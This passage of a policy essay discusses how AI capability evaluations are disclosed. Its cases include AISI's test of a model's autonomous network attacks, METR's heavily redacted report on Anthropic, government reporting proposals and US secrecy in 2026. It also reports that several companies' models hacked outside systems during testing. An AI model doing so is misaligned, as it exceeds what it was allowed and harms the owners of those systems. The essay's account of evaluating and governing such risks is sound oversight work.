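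One detail that AISI published comes close to explaining how to carry out an attack. AISI let the model use up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt and found that performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker can infer that using more tokens per attempt will get further. But this inference requires no special insight, and the attacker would still need a capable model.

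The publication also gave defenders specific information. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had network access, and recommended security updates, access controls and thorough logging. It also explained that the score might exaggerate the danger because the simulated network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Without those caveats, a reader could easily have taken "6 out of 10" to be the odds of taking over a real company. On balance, AISI seems to have chosen well, since it disclosed a good deal about what the model could do and very little about how to do it.

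### Did the disclosures spur anyone else?

If the claim about results is right, the Mythos disclosures should have made other people want such models. There are some signs of demand, such as the American organisations that took Mythos back in June and the autumn's rise in attacks with AI agents. But these organisations and attackers wanted to use models rather than build them, so this is weak evidence that a published score led anyone to start building a rival to Mythos.

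There is better evidence that rivals were already close. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview's first score. AISI published the GPT-5.5 result in May, about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which is too little time to plan and train a leading model in response. Epoch AI, a research institute, also found the early version of Mythos Preview very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, though it considers the version given to Anthropic's partners much stronger. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders in general performance, rather than hacking, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

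The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has testified that progress was on trend. AISI's measurements only partly support this. In February the institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time an expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Even a large jump would make little difference to timing, because at the older rate a model two doublings ahead of the trend is only about nine months early.

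GPT-5.5 shows that at least one competitor did not need the Mythos results to get started, but not whether the results led OpenAI or anyone else to spend more afterwards. Nobody can separate the effect of AISI's figures from the effects of Anthropic's announcement, the press coverage or the model's use by dozens of organisations. The state programmes that Shevlane and colleagues worried about most would probably be secret, so seeing no new ones is hardly reassuring.

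### Who decides what to redact

AISI is a government body, and its posts on Mythos Preview do not mention any redactions. Private evaluators who work inside a company usually have to let the company read their reports and remove material before publication.

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The ability to speed up AI research is one of the dangerous abilities on the 2023 list. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential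 information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

This 2023 worry about competition deserves some weight, because if rivals copy whatever speeds up Anthropic's research, dangerous models arrive sooner and defenders have less time to prepare. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and readers who cannot see the material cannot tell which purpose a given cut served. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration from continuing. He would have liked fewer redactions but thought them acceptable if they were necessary to get the report.

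Redacting this evidence is a serious loss because, according to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second group of experts would be most useful. Redaction on this scale isn't inevitable. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions except where noted.

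The episode also shows the risk of telling the public only which side of a threshold a company is on. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the confidential text that METR read, the central estimate was just short of a doubling, and the true figure could plausibly be more than double. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders learned how close Anthropic was to the threshold only because METR had read both versions.

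OpenAI also agreed terms with four groups that month, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have described their publication rights in some detail. Apollo Research's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

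According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research laboratory has editorial control over its report. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. In this respect, the arrangement resembles METR's with Anthropic, under which METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them.

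Transluce also agreed not to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This follows the 2023 advice to hold back details until deployment, but the same restriction would have kept METR from publishing much of what it reported, since METR drew on test scores for Anthropic's internal models. A company can speed up its research with a model it never releases.

Critics of OpenAI's programme have focused on what the assessors can see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A report with few redactions could still miss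 a great deal, because evidence the assessors never saw would not be marked as redacted.

The agreements also differ in who receives the full text. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about redactions. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but still part of the wider organisation. Anthropic has refused to give METR's unredacted report to a House of Commons committee. White (2026), writing for Anthropic in a letter of 4 December titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess." Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons committee, replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking to see the report in confidence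 by 11 December.

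## Deciding what governments should see that the public does not

Byrne was asking for something between publishing a report and keeping it inside the company. Scholars at GovAI, CSET and elsewhere have been designing such arrangements since 2023. They broadly agree that governments should learn some things about AI models that the public does not, but they differ over who else should get the information and how long the public should wait for it.

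### Four proposals for reporting

Mulani and Whittlestone suggested a voluntary pilot in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, a 2023 post on GovAI's blog. AI companies would send "training run reports" on their largest or most general models to the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. Each report would give the results of the company's tests, including tests for dangerous abilities, and the amount, type and location of the computing hardware. The company would send a first version before training began, ideally a month ahead, and fuller versions during training, before release and afterwards.

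Three companies had just promised Britain early access to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone thought officials would also need reports from the companies, because the government lacked the expertise to run some of the tests and could not test models that had not been built yet. They worried that reports might leak to rivals or criminals, so under their proposal only a few trusted staff would see them in full. They also worried that companies might stop looking for dangers if officials could use the results against them, so the government might have to promise limits on how it would use the information.

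*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which has co-authors from GovAI, CSET and Google DeepMind, proposes that developers report to other participating developers and independent experts as well as the government. Under its method, differential disclosure, recipients get different amounts of detail about the same finding. If a criminal used a model to break into a company's network, for example, the developer would describe the incident to all three groups but tell only the government how it had trained the model. Developers would receive other companies' reports only if they contributed their own. A developer might also tell only some government bodies about a dangerous ability.

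The scheme protects trade secrets better than it prevents misuse. In an example about biological weapons, only the government would learn which papers and datasets went into training. Yet other developers and outside experts would receive details of the testers' elicitation techniques, which Shevlane and colleagues had told evaluators to handle with care. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could intercept or misuse the reports, and would require the experts to have strong information security. Sorting the details by hazard as well as commercial value would be safer, because a rival could then learn what its own model might be capable of without learning how to elicit it.

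*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), focuses on getting warnings to people who can act on them. Its proposal borrows from computer security, where flaws are customarily disclosed in private first. Anyone who finds a dangerous ability, whether a developer, an outside tester or a government evaluator, would report it to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would judge how serious it is and alert the right defenders. These might include government agencies, AI companies, cloud providers or DNA synthesis firms, because there is no single maker to write a patch.

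In one of their scenarios, a company discovers partway through training that its model is far better than earlier ones at attacking critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA confirms the result, the company tightens its security, and agencies use the model to find and patch flaws. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and does little damage with it.

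A year may be optimistic, since AISI found a gap of four or five months between closed and open-weight models on narrow hacking tasks. The scheme also depends on a clear definition of a dangerous ability, and many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions were too vague. Companies might overwhelm the coordinator with reports to avoid liability, or report too little if they doubted that the law protected a particular report.

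CSET started from what the public should know. CSET's blog post *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from 2025, lists three things that every leading AI company should make public, under legal compulsion if necessary:

- the specification it uses in training to define how its models should behave
- enough evidence about its handling of risks, including test results, for outside experts to judge whether it keeps to its own safety framework
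- who has access to the most advanced capabilities, especially ones such as hacking and military strategy that could help individuals gain power

The CSET post treats new capabilities and harmful incidents as more sensitive. The government might want "strategic ambiguity" about what the best models can do, "at least temporarily", while policymakers prepare a response. A body such as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, could receive the information and pass it to agencies that can use it. CSET still sees strong reasons to publish relatively sensitive information. Civil society cannot respond to capabilities it does not know about, and too much government secrecy could cause mistrust and misunderstanding between countries.

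Mistrust might also start weapons programmes, which complicates the earlier worry about publishing results. A foreign government that cannot tell what American models can do may assume the worst and build its own. A published score at least limits the guesswork, particularly if it comes with caveats like those AISI attached to Mythos Preview's results.

| Proposal | What developers report | Who receives it | When |
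|---|---|---|---|
| Mulani and Whittlestone | Test results and computing hardware | One British government office | Before and during training, before and after release |
| Kolt and colleagues | Training details, risks, incidents and safeguards | Government gets everything; participating developers and independent experts get the parts on risks, incidents and safeguards | Left open |
| O’Brien and colleagues | Evidence of dangerous abilities | A coordinator, then whoever can defend against them | Early, before the public learns of them |
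| CSET | Specifications, risk evidence, who has access, new capabilities and incidents | The public, with a government body handling the most sensitive parts | Any ambiguity about capabilities might be temporary |

Confidential reports are hard to check because outside readers can't see them and notice what a company left out. CSET therefore wants a secure line for employees to tell the government when a company breaks its commitments, and legal protection for those who use it.

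Some American states already require AI developers to give some information to the public and other information to officials. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to officials within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their frameworks and report incidents to officials within 72 hours, according to a November report in The Paypers.

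### Executive Order 14409

The federal government took a more secretive approach in 2026. On 2 June, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to create a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which officials help choose. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

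For a model like Mythos Preview, the government's 30-day preview would come before companies such as Apple and Microsoft received the model, and the public might wait much longer. If open-weight models catch up four or five months after a release, a month's preview gives the government roughly 20 to 25% more time to prepare. A report during training, as in the IAPS scenario, could give it considerably more.

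The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed would instead collect warnings about what models can do. O'Brien was nonetheless among the researchers who broadly welcomed the order in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*. O'Brien wanted the process to include models that a company uses only internally, since companies may keep their most capable models to themselves. A colleague, Theo Bearman, noted that independent evaluators had no apparent role and that the focus on hacking could leave the government unaware of biological and other dangers.

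The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies two further weaknesses. Important developers can decline to take part, and federal systems that hold sensitive details about models are an attractive target for hackers. Mulani and Whittlestone had hoped to limit the second risk by confining the reports to a tiny team.

Officials finished the framework for the preview by the August deadline but did not release it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had commented on a draft. According to The Next Web, the framework was not classified, but an official said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported in September that the government had handed over 132 pages of records.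 The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

CAISI had been testing models before release and publishing some of its findings. On 9 June The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told it to pause those reports while agencies carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's article, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The officials were increasingly concerned that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. Some others in the administration thought the order gave a new group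 work that CAISI was already doing.

The pause was still in effect in November. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News, says the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

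The centre has kept some public work going, though mostly on methods. In October the company Scale published DualChem, a test of models' risks in chemistry made in partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On 24 November the centre asked for public comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out particular tasks, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI.)

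### How much of the secrecy helps security

The government is withholding its tests, its results and the rules of its review, and the case for secrecy is much stronger for some of these than for others.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. Hickok (2026), a critic of Trump's AI executive order, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that classifying the tests stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also stops developers from training on the questions. Jake Taylor, who established CAISI, argues that safety tests should be public so that others can check the results. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) cites several companies' models that hacked outside systems during testing as a reason for consistent checks. The two positions are compatible, since the government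 could publish some tests and keep others secret.

Whether to publish the results is harder to decide, because a surprising score might prompt a hostile government to invest. But AISI had already published scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 by the time CAISI reportedly received its instruction, so withholding American results for those models could conceal little. Hickok also points out that if results are withheld, many security staff at companies running critical infrastructure will never learn how capable the models are, even though they would have to defend against the attacks.

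The security argument is weaker still for CAISI's reports on Chinese models. CAISI had published serious flaws in DeepSeek's open models, which anyone can examine. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, praised that work for helping businesses avoid unsafe products. In a letter of 30 June, published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible. He also supported the NSA's role, so he evidently saw no conflict between classified testing and some public reporting.

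Secrecy is hardest to justify for the rules of the review process. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, but argues that companies, customers and members of Congress should be able to find out what makes a model subject to review, how long the review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal and what the public will learn. In August roughly 100 organisations had access through the government's process, and officials had published no criteria for choosing them, which is the kind of information CSET wanted made public.

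Export controls offer a precedent. For decades the United States has published the technical thresholds at which encryption or computer hardware becomes subject to them, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy suggests doing the same for AI, and also publishing yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

Under a voluntary scheme, it hardly matters if a public threshold shows developers how to stay just below it, because a developer that wants to avoid review can decline. Knowing the length of a review or the procedure for appeal would not help anyone attack a computer.

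None of the four proposals recommends secrecy this broad. Kolt and colleagues would send information about dangers to independent experts as well as the government, and they want the officials who receive it to be independent, technically competent and good at keeping secrets. The NSA is well suited to protecting the information. Independence is less certain, because the civilian testing centre reports informally to the White House and cannot publish an evaluation that its superiors dislike.

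### Two discoveries about encryption

Events at the end of November 2026 provide a better case for keeping something from the public. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. One of its internal models had found the results. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The attack uses a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means the work grows far more slowly with the size of the problem than the exponential rate cryptographers would like.

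The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards built on lattices. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. On 3 December NIST said it remained confident in its standards.

That same week, US officials urged a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discoveries were unrelated to Anthropic's work. Officials said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

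Shevlane and Dafoe's questions help explain why the two cases might call for different treatment. Few if any attackers could use Anthropic's method soon, because it needs a powerful quantum computer and does not break the current standards. Defenders can use it straight away. Many organisations are only now adopting lattice encryption, and a weakness is far easier to correct before everyone has installed the encryption. Publication also let outside experts establish that the standards still held, which helps anyone deciding whether to adopt them.

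Encryption already in use is more like Blaze's master-key locks. It is built into websites, bank systems, phones and industrial equipment, and their owners will need a long time to replace it all. If somebody published a practical attack before they finished, criminals could use it on every system not yet updated. Replacement also cannot protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded and could decrypt later.

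Officials disclosed that a problem existed but not how to exploit it. Other researchers, including hostile ones, learned from the announcement that there was something to find. Total silence would probably have been worse, because few organisations would pay for an urgent replacement without being told why. But because the details are secret, outside cryptographers cannot check the warning as they checked Anthropic's results, and an organisation with thousands of systems is unsure which to replace first. Differential disclosure could help if officials told the makers of encryption software in confidence which products were most exposed, and published the full findings once most users had switched.
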